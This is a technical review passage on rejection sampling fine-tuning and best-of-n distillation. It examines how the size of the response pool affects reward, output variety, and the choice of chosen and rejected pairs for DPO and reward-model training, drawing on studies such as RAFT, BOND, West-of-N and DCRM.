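In each round of rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model generates n responses to each prompt in a batch, a judge scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, as if a person had written it. The updated model then generates the responses for the next round.

In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) ran this loop on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, with 2,048 prompts per round and a reward model as the judge. They stopped when the reward leveled off. *RAFT* is one of the few studies that vary the pool size. In the table, variety is the number of distinct two-word sequences in the model's answers divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

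| Pool size n | Sampling temperature | Reward on test prompts | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.772 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.180 | 0.237 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.251 | 0.239 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 2.329 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.143 | 0.263 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 2.294 | 0.258 |

At a temperature of 0.85, increasing the pool from eight responses to 32 raised the final reward by 0.15, about a tenth of the gain from training with pools of eight. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, people preferred the model trained with pools of 32 in 40 cases and the one trained with pools of eight in 24, with 36 ties. Although the pool was four times as large, training took only about 7 hours instead of 5, because it converged in 10 to 12 rounds instead of 15 to 18.

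The variety scores barely depend on pool size, but this is weak evidence that large pools are harmless, because the scores measure variety across answers to different prompts. A model that gave the same answer every time it was asked the same question could still score well. Sampling temperature affected the scores more than pool size did. Pools of 32 at a temperature of 1.0 gave both a higher reward and more variety than pools of eight at 0.85, so a developer can sample at a higher temperature to get a more varied pool and rely on the pool's size to keep the winners good.

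RAFT also shows how far real training is from the theory. If the model learned each round exactly, fifteen rounds of best-of-8 would equal one round of picking the best of about 35 trillion responses. Before any training, picking the best of eight responses from the starting model at a temperature of 0.85 gave a reward of 2.91. After all its rounds, the trained model reached only 2.18. The two figures may not come from the same prompts and sampling settings, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many rounds of training did not match best-of-8 sampling from the starting model.

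### What Llama 2 forgot between rounds

Meta used the same loop for *Llama 2*, training five successive versions of the chat model as new human preference data came in. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated pools of responses, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the winners from those pools. Meta trained the first four versions with rejection sampling fine-tuning alone and added a stage of PPO for the fifth.

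At first, each version learned only from winners that the previous version had generated. Overall performance kept improving, but the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta responded by adding the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data. It reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

A skill can disappear even if no judge selects against it. If few winners in a round contain rhymes, the next model has few examples of rhyming to learn from and produces fewer rhymes for the judge to choose from. Winners from earlier rounds work somewhat like reference data, because they keep responses in the training mix that the latest model has stopped producing. But they have already been through selection, so unlike a fixed reference distribution, they don't preserve the original model's full range.

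### Keeping every correct answer

Developers still fine-tune on winners, often as one stage among several, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Ultra. When a program can check the answers, they can keep every correct response instead of a single winner.

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, studied such a recipe with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on example solutions. In every later round, the model generated 50 responses per problem, and the next version trained on every response with the right final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.9%. Across tasks, the gains generally flattened or slightly reversed after four or five rounds.

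A filter that keeps every correct response only removes the wrong ones, so two correct solutions keep the same relative frequency whether the pool contains four responses or 50. Best-of-n, by contrast, makes the top response up to n times as likely. With this filter, a larger pool mainly provides more training examples and leaves fewer problems without any correct solution.

The filter favors easy problems. In a pool of 50 responses, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 45 examples on average, while one that it solves 2% of the time contributes one. The ratio stays the same for every pool size unless the developer caps the number of examples per problem. This imbalance may help explain why the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened when Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems of five difficulty levels.

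### Why a model learns so little from each winner

Winners are not very different from ordinary responses. With n = 8, the KL divergence between the winners' distribution and the reference model is 1.20 nats for a whole response. If a response is 100 tokens long and each token has about one nat of unpredictability, the imitation loss starts at roughly 100 nats, and learning the judge's preferences can reduce it by only 1.2. The rest comes from the model's ordinary variation in wording, which training cannot reduce.

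This arithmetic fits the marginal gain that Gui and colleagues got from a single round. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that plain fine-tuning on winners could not achieve high reward while staying close to the reference model.

Imitation can be the better choice, however. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* compares fine-tuning on good examples with training a reward model and picking the response it scores highest from a pool, for the simple task of generating strings of bits. The paper proves that fine-tuning handles long responses better if the model being trained can represent the right answer exactly.

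### Matching the best-of-n distribution directly

Picking the best of n responses requires generating n responses for every answer, so several methods try to train the model to do as well with just one. They reduce the divergence between the model and the best-of-n distribution, which multiplies a response's probability under the reference model by n × u^(n−1), where u is the response's percentile among the reference model's responses.

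KL divergence is not symmetrical, so there are two ways to measure the gap:

forward KL = KL(best-of-n, model)

backward KL = KL(model, best-of-n)

The forward version averages over winners, and fine-tuning on winners is exactly the way to reduce it. The developer has to generate n responses for each training example. The backward version averages over the model's own responses, good and bad. When rewards never tie, reducing it is the same as maximizing

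(n − 1) × average of ln u − KL(model, reference)

As before, ln u serves as the reward and β is 1/(n − 1). But developers can now set n to 100 without generating 100 responses for each example, if they can estimate u.

The logarithm makes avoiding bad responses the priority. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the median to the top. Because the reward depends only on rank, a few responses with extreme scores cannot dominate training.

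### How the two divergences treat variety

The choice between the two divergences matters only when the model cannot match the target exactly, because a perfect match makes both zero. Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of 49.5% each and a bad one 1%, and the model can learn only one of two distributions. The spread-out distribution gives each answer a third, while the narrow one gives one good answer 98% and the other two answers 1% each.

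| Shape of the model | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out: 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow: 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for almost never producing something that the target often produces. It therefore favors the spread-out shape, which tends to preserve variety but also keep some bad responses. Backward KL penalizes a model for producing what the target avoids, but only slightly for dropping a good answer, so it favors the narrow shape and tends to remove variety along with the bad responses.

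*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) trains a model to reduce a weighted average of forward and backward KL, known as the Jeffreys divergence. The paper tested this by training a summarization model towards best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. Weighting the two divergences equally brought the model close to the target on both measures, whereas training on either one alone left the other high. The equal mixture also raised the model's typical reward percentile about as much as pure backward KL did, while pure forward KL raised it less. The paper did not measure the variety of the summaries directly, so the benefit for variety is an inference from the lower forward KL.

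### What these methods gain over ordinary reinforcement learning

Amini and colleagues use backward KL alone in a method they call variational best-of-n. Before training, they generate a few hundred reference responses per prompt to estimate u, then optimize the objective with PPO. In their first test, they trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, running each method at several strengths. Of the trained models that no other trained model beat on both win rate and KL divergence, 50% came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO and 4% from ordinary PPO. When they measured average reward instead of win rate, the shares were 50%, 10% and 33%. Generating many responses and picking the best still outperformed every trained model.

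They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, setting n to 100 for variational best-of-n and β to 0.05 for ordinary PPO. The two performed about equally at high sampling temperatures, but variational best-of-n did clearly better at low ones. Because they tested each method at only one strength, part of the difference could come from how strongly each optimized the reward.

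Large values of n magnify errors in methods that rely on estimates of u. If a response truly beats 90% of the others but the estimate is 95%, the multiplier u^(n−1) comes out 2.2 times too large with n = 16 and 30 times too large with n = 64. Sessa and colleagues therefore keep n at 2 and train the model to match the best of two responses from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the model's own recent weights. As the anchor improves, so does the target, and the gains add up as they do over repeated rounds of best-of-2.

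This version, J-BOND, needs one response from the model and two from the anchor for each prompt. For the forward part, the model imitates the better anchor response. For the backward part, the model's response receives a penalty of ln 16 (about 2.77) if it scores below both anchor responses, and no penalty otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is ln 0.5 (about −0.69), the value the formula gives.

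On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, at any of four penalty strengths. Its best version solved 54.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 45.4% for the best REINFORCE version. Its advantage in side-by-side comparisons of chat answers was much smaller, between 0.01 and 0.03 points on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. J-BOND differs from REINFORCE in several ways, including the moving anchor and the averaged weights, so the best-of-n target may not explain all of the improvement.

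BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose, generates a real pool and uses both its best and its worst response. One part of the loss imitates the best. The other compares how much more likely each of the two has become since training began, and pulls the difference in logarithms towards the average value that an exact best-of-n model would have:

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

The loss aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, so it does not keep pushing them apart. The target is 1 for pools of two, 5.5 for pools of four and 18.2 for pools of eight. Gui and colleagues report high win rates with little change in other qualities of the text, such as length. The method did less well in Amini and colleagues' comparison, where it produced only 4% of the unbeaten models on win rate and 7% on average reward, and its summaries got much worse at high sampling temperatures. Each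 team found that its own method worked best, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

### How researchers measure variety

A direct measure of variety is the share of distinct answers. If 100 attempts at a math problem produce five different final answers, the share is 5%. The same calculation works for distinct equations or sequences of words. A low share is not always a fault, because a model that is always right gives the same final answer every time.

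Semantic similarity measures how close responses are in meaning. A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then average the similarity over all pairs of responses and subtract the result from 1, which gives a score that rises with variety.

Success within k attempts, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then

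pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different results at larger k. If a model has a 50% chance on every problem, at least one of four attempts succeeds 94% of the time. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 50% for every k. Pass@k therefore shows whether a model is missing correct answers because its responses lack variety, although it also rises when the model becomes more accurate.

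### What happened to variety in trained models

Wu and colleagues measured the variety of 50 Mistral-7B responses per problem by counting distinct word sequences, assessing semantic variety and, for math, counting distinct equations. All three measures fell over successive rounds of training, for both correct and incorrect responses. Every pool contained 50 responses, so the experiment can't show whether pool size affected the loss of variety.

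The loss of variety among correct responses is more surprising, because a filter that keeps every correct solution leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. A model that learned the filtered data exactly would produce the same mix of correct solutions to each problem as before. Rare solutions can drop out by chance when the pool is finite, but fine-tuning may also make a model's most common solutions even more common.

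In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) report results that support that second explanation. They fine-tuned two small models on a fixed set of solutions to 30,000 math problems. Pass@1 kept rising over ten passes through the data, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. In 100 attempts per GSM8K problem, one of the models, Gemma-2-2B, gave fewer distinct answers and used fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations as training went on. Pool size cannot have caused this, because the training involved no comparison pool. The effect was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on broader reasoning data, where pass@32 kept rising but more slowly.

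Wu and colleagues also examined problems that Mistral-7B got wrong after the first round of training but right after several. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the first-round model solved almost all of them. This is weak evidence for multiple-choice questions, since 64 guesses will nearly always include the right option. For math and programming, it suggests that training mostly made the model choose solutions it could already produce, as expected when training selects from a model's own responses.

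*Llama 2* shows that the loss of variety depends on the type of prompt. Meta generated 25 responses to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at a range of temperatures and measured how much the wording overlapped. Raising the temperature still produced variety on creative prompts, but later versions of the model gave increasingly similar responses to factual prompts even at high temperatures, which is arguably an improvement because the answers are more consistent. Meta did not vary the pool size in this test either, and the later versions had also gone through PPO.

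Preference training can reduce variety even when each training example contains only two responses, as in DPO. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. They attribute this to the KL penalty. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model produces both equally often, the ideal solution with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. They did not vary the number of responses compared, n, so this too is evidence that preference training reduces variety, not that n affects the loss.

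### Keeping the pool and changing the selection

A large pool contains more unusual responses than a small one, but best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring one. Diverse Preference Optimization, a method from 2025, instead sets a quality threshold and trains the model to prefer the rarest response above it over the most common response below it.

When training chooses the rarest response above a quality threshold, a larger pool can increase variety. Suppose 5% of a model's stories are both good and unusual. The chance that a pool contains at least one of them is 19% with four stories, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. But the chosen response is usually not the best. If rewards follow a normal distribution and rarity is unrelated to quality, choosing the rarest of the top four in a pool of 16 gives an average reward of 1.20 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16.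 A higher threshold narrows this gap but leaves fewer responses to choose from.

The developer must also decide what counts as rare. It is easy to count how often each name or final answer appears, but almost every long response is unique, and a measure based on wording may reward odd phrasing instead of new ideas.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, change the rewards in reinforcement learning. A correct response gets a bonus that grows as its probability under the starting model, q, falls:

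reward = 1 − γ × ln q

The constant γ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the starting model uses one correct method nine times as often as another. Ordinary KL-penalized training keeps the ratio at 9 to 1. If γ is half of β, the ratio becomes 3 to 1, and if γ equals β, the two methods become equally common.

Incorrect responses get no such bonus. When Gai and colleagues gave every response a bonus for being unlikely, performance improved on a number puzzle with many solutions but fell on a set of math problems with few. When they gave the bonus only to correct responses, both pass@1 and pass@k improved, by up to 6.7% on a set of competition problems. The method needs a reliable judge of correctness, because otherwise it would give the largest bonuses to rare responses that the judge had wrongly accepted.

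Dang and colleagues average the weights of the latest model with those of an early version from the same training run, without changing how responses are selected. On math problems, this recovered most of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. When Gemma-2-2B made many attempts at each problem and a reward model or majority vote picked the final answer, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the latest version. Averaging takes almost no extra compute, but the developer must have saved a version of the model from before its responses became less varied.

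### Soft Preference Learning and its cost

Slocum and colleagues' own remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part, cross-entropy, keeps the model's responses plausible under the reference model. The other, entropy, measures how spread out the model's own responses are. An ordinary KL penalty gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning keeps β for cross-entropy but gives entropy a separate weight, α, and the ideal solution becomes

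p(y) proportional to q(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Raising α flattens the distribution. In the example where 80% of raters prefer one answer and β = 0.1, that answer's share falls from 99.9999% to 99.9% when α is 0.2, to 94% when α is 0.5, and to 80% when α is 1. The 80% share matches the raters' own split, and one round of selection by a noisy judge would produce the same share with an unlimited pool.

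To test the method, Slocum and colleagues generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured semantic similarity and had GPT-4o mini rate how much the responses differed in content and in the views they expressed. At a given level of quality, Soft Preference Learning produced more variety than a DPO model sampled at higher temperatures. Raising the DPO model's temperature soon led to nonsense. Soft Preference Learning also lost quality at high values of α, and the best results came from values well short of full proportionality. Some disagreement among raters is error, so a model that reproduces all of the disagreement also reproduces the errors.

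In math, the benefit of Soft Preference Learning depended on how hard the problem was and how many attempts the model had. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts each, it solved 10% more than DPO, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. It also did better when the model had only one attempt, because a model trained with DPO puts most of its probability on the answer most likely to be right.

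## Does a larger pool make better pairs for preference training?

DPO and similar methods train on two responses from each pool, a chosen one and a rejected one, rather than on the winner alone. A larger pool usually contains both a better response to choose and a worse one to reject. In experiments with DPO, pools of five made much better pairs than pools of two. But when pools had at least 60 responses, pairing the best with the worst often made the trained model worse, mainly because the rejected response was too extreme for the model to learn much from it.

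### Best against worst, or best against random

If rewards follow a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. In a pool of 64, the best response scores on average 2.4 standard deviations above a randomly chosen other response and 4.7 above the worst.

When the gap between two responses is wide, the judge is more likely to have ranked them correctly. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, use this to train reward models without extra human labels. They first train a judge on half of a set of human comparisons. For each prompt in the other half, a language model generates 64 responses, and the judge runs a knockout to find the best and the worst. They then train a new reward model on equal numbers of these pairs and the human comparisons.

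The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is how often the reward model matches human comparisons that were not in its training data. The win rate is how often the response that the reward model picks from 64 beats a single response, according to a separately trained judge.

| Pairs added to the human comparisons | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
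| Two responses, labeled by the judge | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With only two responses, the judge has to label every pair, including those it can barely tell apart, and the new reward model learns the judge's mistakes. The benefit of best-against-worst pairs kept growing as Pace and colleagues increased n to 64. In their experiments, these pairs helped about as much as the same number of extra human comparisons, or more. One likely reason is that the language model wrote the responses itself, whereas the human data often compared text from other models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the pairs from pools of two came from the same model and did not help.

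The good-and-bad example shows why a random loser adds less. Suppose a judge prefers a good response to a bad one 75% of the time and ranks each pool by the Plackett-Luce rule. With pools of four, when a best-and-worst pair contains one good and one bad response, the good one is on top 88% of the time. When a best-and-random pair contains one of each, the good one is on top only 75% of the time, however large the pool. The judge is three times as likely to rank a given good response first as a given bad one, and the loser is drawn at random from the rest, so the odds stay at 3 to 1.

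### DPO stops improving as pools grow

While Pace and colleagues trained reward models, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested best-against-worst pairs for training the language model itself with DPO. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two were Instruct models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions, and two were base models that Xiao and colleagues first fine-tuned on example conversations. Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair.

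They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a judge model compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. The figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Model | Before DPO | Pools of 2 | Pools of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
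| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |

All four models did better with pools of five responses than with pools of two, and three of them gained a lot. Xiao and colleagues then increased the pools to as many as 200 responses. The Llama base model's results fluctuated without improving overall, and the Mistral base model's tended to fall. Mistral Instruct improved slightly and then declined.

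The decline was clearest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also tested with pools of 400. The middle column shows where the worst response would fall on average if rewards were normally distributed.

| Pool size n | Worst response, in standard deviations below the mean | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 42.0% |

The SimPO paper, which introduced a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, reported 48.2% for DPO on this model with pools of five. The drop from that figure to 42.0% is about six points. But Xiao and colleagues' own run with pools of five scored 45.2%, so about half of the drop may come from differences between the two teams' training. SimPO itself fell from 53.7% in its original paper with pools of five to 44.6% in Xiao and colleagues' run with pools of 400. This suggests that the problem is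 not specific to DPO's loss, although differences in training may explain part of this drop too.

### Which response to reject

To find out which response in the pair was causing the problem, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt and selected seven by reward: the worst, the best, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven form 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, producing 84 trained models.

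In most cases, the most successful pairs combined a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2% when trained on these pairs, about five points more than when trained on pairs of the best and worst responses. None of the pairs made a model perform worse than it did before DPO.

They repeated part of the experiment with 400 responses per prompt, again with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

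| Rejected response | Chosen: the best of 400 | Chosen: 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| The worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 above | 28.4% | – |

In Xiao and colleagues' results, when the chosen response was the best of 400, it made little difference whether the rejected one was average or two standard deviations below average. Rejecting the very worst response, or one well above average, was clearly a mistake. These results support a looser rule than their conclusion that rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean is crucial.

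They also tried responses three and four standard deviations below the mean, which did about as badly as the worst response. This is unsurprising because the lowest of 200 normally distributed rewards is only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to either point was usually the worst one.

Their remedy is to choose the best of all n responses but reject the worst of only five. All four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, performance rose and then leveled off. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics did not fall.

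Xiao and colleagues use the worst of five responses to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but their table suggests that this difference hardly matters. They report a win rate of 49.1% for their method with 400 responses, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best response with the worst. But the same scores appear in their results for pairs whose rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, so the 49.1% may not come from the worst-of-five version.

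### Why an extreme rejected response teaches little

DPO gives each response an implicit reward of β × ln(p(y)/q(y)), where p is the model in training and q is the reference model. If m is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the loss for the pair is

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−m)))

and the strength of the pair's effect on the next update is proportional to 1 / (1 + exp(m)).

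At the start of training, p and q are the same, so m is 0 for every pair, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. Once the model has separated the two responses by m = 2, the weight falls to 0.12, and at m = 4 it is 0.02. Pairs that are easy to tell apart therefore soon contribute little to training.

The worst of 400 responses may have an obvious fault, such as breaking off in the middle or repeating itself. A model can learn to separate it from the best response by avoiding that fault, without learning what makes a good answer better than a decent one. Avoiding the fault also improves the model little, because the worst of 400 comes, on average, from the bottom 0.25% of its responses. The worst of five comes, on average, from the 17th percentile, where the model's ordinary mistakes are.

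The training loss fits this account. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger pool gave a lower loss, even though the win rate fell at the largest sizes. When Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with a response two standard deviations above the mean, the loss barely changed, which suggests that the model could not distinguish the two.

Xiao and colleagues interpret the low loss on best-against-worst pairs as overfitting, meaning that the model learned quirks of the training pairs that do not carry over to new prompts. The loss curves alone do not prove this, because easy pairs would produce a low loss even without overfitting. Comparing the training loss with the loss on unseen pairs would be a better test.

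They also argue that the gap in reward between the best and worst of n responses grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and that a gap this large leaves almost nothing to learn. But DPO's loss does not contain the reward model's scores, so a pair with a large gap starts with the same weight as any other pair and loses weight only as the model learns to separate the two responses.

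### What reward do the pairs teach?

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. They get an exact answer for a perfect judge when the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same source, not a loser from the same pool. With unlimited data, the learned reward is

r(y) = ln(probability that y wins a pool / probability that the source generates y) + constant

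If the source is unlikely to generate the same response twice, the ratio is the best-of-n multiplier, n × u^(n−1), where u is the response's percentile. The reward is then (n − 1) × ln u, up to a constant.

This reward ranks responses in the same order as the judge does for any pool size n, but the margins between responses grow in proportion to n − 1. The margin between a response at the 90th percentile and the median response is 0.59 with pools of two, 1.8 with pools of four and 8.8 with pools of 16.

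The result has a direct consequence for DPO, which fits its implicit reward in the same way. If the reference model generates the pools, the model that DPO aims for is proportional to

q(y) × u^((n − 1)/β)

This is the best-of-N distribution with N = 1 + (n − 1)/β, where n is the size of the pool the pairs came from. With β = 0.1, pairs from pools of two push the model towards best-of-11, and pairs from pools of five push it towards best-of-41. For this kind of pair, only the ratio of n − 1 to β matters, so doubling n − 1 has the same effect as halving β.

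In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same pool as the chosen one. With a perfect judge, the chosen response is then always the better one, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin, with no finite optimum. With unlimited training, DPO would put all the probability on the best response, whatever the pool size or the penalty weight β. Real training runs stop long before that. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards have a fixed limit, training on pairs from the same pool produces almost the same reward as training on independent pairs once n is large.

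A noisy judge changes the result again, because it puts some pairs in the wrong order, which keeps the margins finite. In the good-and-bad example, best-and-random pairs favor the good response at odds of 3 to 1 for every pool size n, so DPO's target stays the same. Best-and-worst pairs from pools of four favor it at odds of about 7 to 1, which, with β = 1, raises the share of good responses in DPO's target from 75% to 88%. With this kind of judge, a larger pool therefore changes DPO's target if the rejected response is the worst in the pool, but not if it is picked at random.

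### Wider margins, fewer kinds of comparison

Wide margins make the learned ranking more robust because small errors in the estimated rewards are less likely to reverse the order of two responses. But large pools give the reward model a narrower range of comparisons to learn from. Both members of a best-and-worst pair come from the middle half of the reward distribution only if the whole pool does. This happens in 25% of pools of two, 6% of pools of four and about one in 65,000 pools of 16. Pairs from pools of 16 would therefore include almost no comparisons between two middling responses.

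Pukdee and colleagues describe the comparisons as a network that links any two responses that appear in a pair. As n grows, the network for best-against-independent pairs becomes a star with the best response at its center, while the network for best-against-worst pairs shrinks to a single link between the best response and the worst.

They measure coverage by how tightly the training comparisons limit errors on the comparisons that matter in use. In their accuracy guarantee, the error term is proportional to 1/(n² × coverage), so a larger n helps only if coverage falls more slowly than n² rises. They prove that coverage cannot fall faster than exponentially in n, but they do not prove that it falls that fast. In their measurements on artificial and real data, coverage declined as n grew.

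On artificial data, the trade-off made the best pool size depend on the number of training pairs. There were 16 possible responses, a small neural network supplied the true rewards, and the test covered all comparisons equally. With few training pairs, larger pools gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs upward, pools of two did at least as well as larger pools, and with 131,072 pairs they beat pools of eight by up to 10%.

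In an experiment on real data, Pukdee and colleagues generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used a strong reward model as the judge, and trained a separate reward model on the pairs. Larger pools helped when there were few pairs. Smaller pools caught up as the number of pairs grew but did not overtake them. Best-against-worst pairs did better than best-against-random pairs when there were few pairs, and about the same when there were many. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that coverage may matter less in this experiment because the test did not weight all comparisons equally.

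These experiments measure how well a reward model ranks responses, not how well a language model performs after training on the same pairs. Extreme pairs could improve a reward model's rankings and still cause the problems that Xiao and colleagues found with DPO.

The mix of responses in the pool also matters. Pukdee and colleagues kept pools at four, used only 512 pairs, and varied how common responses were in different parts of the reward range. Adding low-scoring responses helped most for judging safety, while adding high-scoring ones hurt accuracy substantially there and also hurt it on grade-school math. Their explanation is that the margin between two responses a reward model must tell apart grows faster with n when more responses fall between them.

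### Should scarce labels mean larger pools?

Pukdee and colleagues recommend large pools when preference labels are scarce and small ones when labels are cheap. In their main example, 2,048 pairs from pools of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from pools of two. Whether the larger pools reduce the number of labels needed depends on what counts as a label. The table assumes that each pair uses a different prompt.

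| | 2,048 pairs, n = 16 | 8,192 pairs, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Choices, if the judge sees the whole pool | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Comparisons, if the judge sees two at a time | 30,720 | 8,192 |

Pukdee and colleagues count about log2 n comparisons for finding the best of n responses, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout, which takes n − 1 comparisons. At that rate, a judge who compares responses in pairs would do nearly four times as much work with the larger pools. A judge who sees the whole pool at once makes a quarter as many choices but has to read twice as many responses. This may be worthwhile for images, which people can judge quickly, but it is unlikely to save effort with long answers.

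The advice therefore holds best when prompts are scarce or when judging a whole pool takes little more work than judging a pair. Based on the same figures, pools of two are better when labelers must read long answers and there are plenty of prompts.

### Choosing a better pair from the same pool

A developer can also improve the pairs without enlarging the pool. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, point out that two responses may differ in ways unrelated to quality, such as tone or formatting, and that DPO teaches the model those differences too. In one test, the chosen response always came from Gemma-2-9B and the rejected one from Mistral-7B. After training on these pairs, Llama-2-7B-Chat used more emojis and bold text, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%.

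Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, divides a pair's difference in reward by its overall difference:

DCRM = (1/(1 + exp(−reward gap)) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability distance + 1)

The edit distance is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other. The probability distance is the difference between the two responses' log probabilities under the reference model. A pair with a reward gap of 0.03 and a total distance of 300 scores higher than one with a gap of 0.04 and a total distance of 500.

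Huang and Goyal generated five responses to each prompt and chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the pair with the widest reward gap. This raised the length-controlled win rate of LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on its own responses, from 22.8% to 24.8%. It made almost no difference for Llama-2-7B-Chat, perhaps because that model's responses to a prompt were already similar.

Another of their comparisons separates the effect of a larger pool from the effect of a better choice. It first uses one response from each of two other models, then the larger sets of responses from the same two models. The chosen and rejected responses always come from different models.

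| Model in training | One response from each | Larger pool, widest reward gap | Larger pool, highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 20.0% | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 22.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% |

The larger pool added about two points for each model even with the usual way of choosing pairs. Choosing pairs by DCRM added another 0.6 to 2.8 points without generating more responses. But the selection still has to account for the reward gap. When Huang and Goyal ignored it and picked the two most similar responses, Llama-2-7B-Chat reached only 14.8% after training on its own answers, compared with 22.4% for the usual pairs.

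### Thirty responses from thirty models

In the ActiveUltraFeedback experiments, each of the 30 responses in a pool came from a different model. Melikidze and colleagues chose pairs in several ways, then used each set of pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train reward models. The table shows gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model's gain is averaged over four tests covering math, following instructions, truthfulness and chat.

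| Choice of pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four against a random loser | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Wide predicted gap, with random variation | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Widest plausible gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

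Pairing the best of four responses with a random loser did no better than random pairing for the language model, which fits the calculation for the Plackett-Luce judge. Pairing the best of all 30 responses with the worst did much better, raising the chat score by 0.289 and truthfulness by 0.150, although the score for following instructions fell by 0.016.

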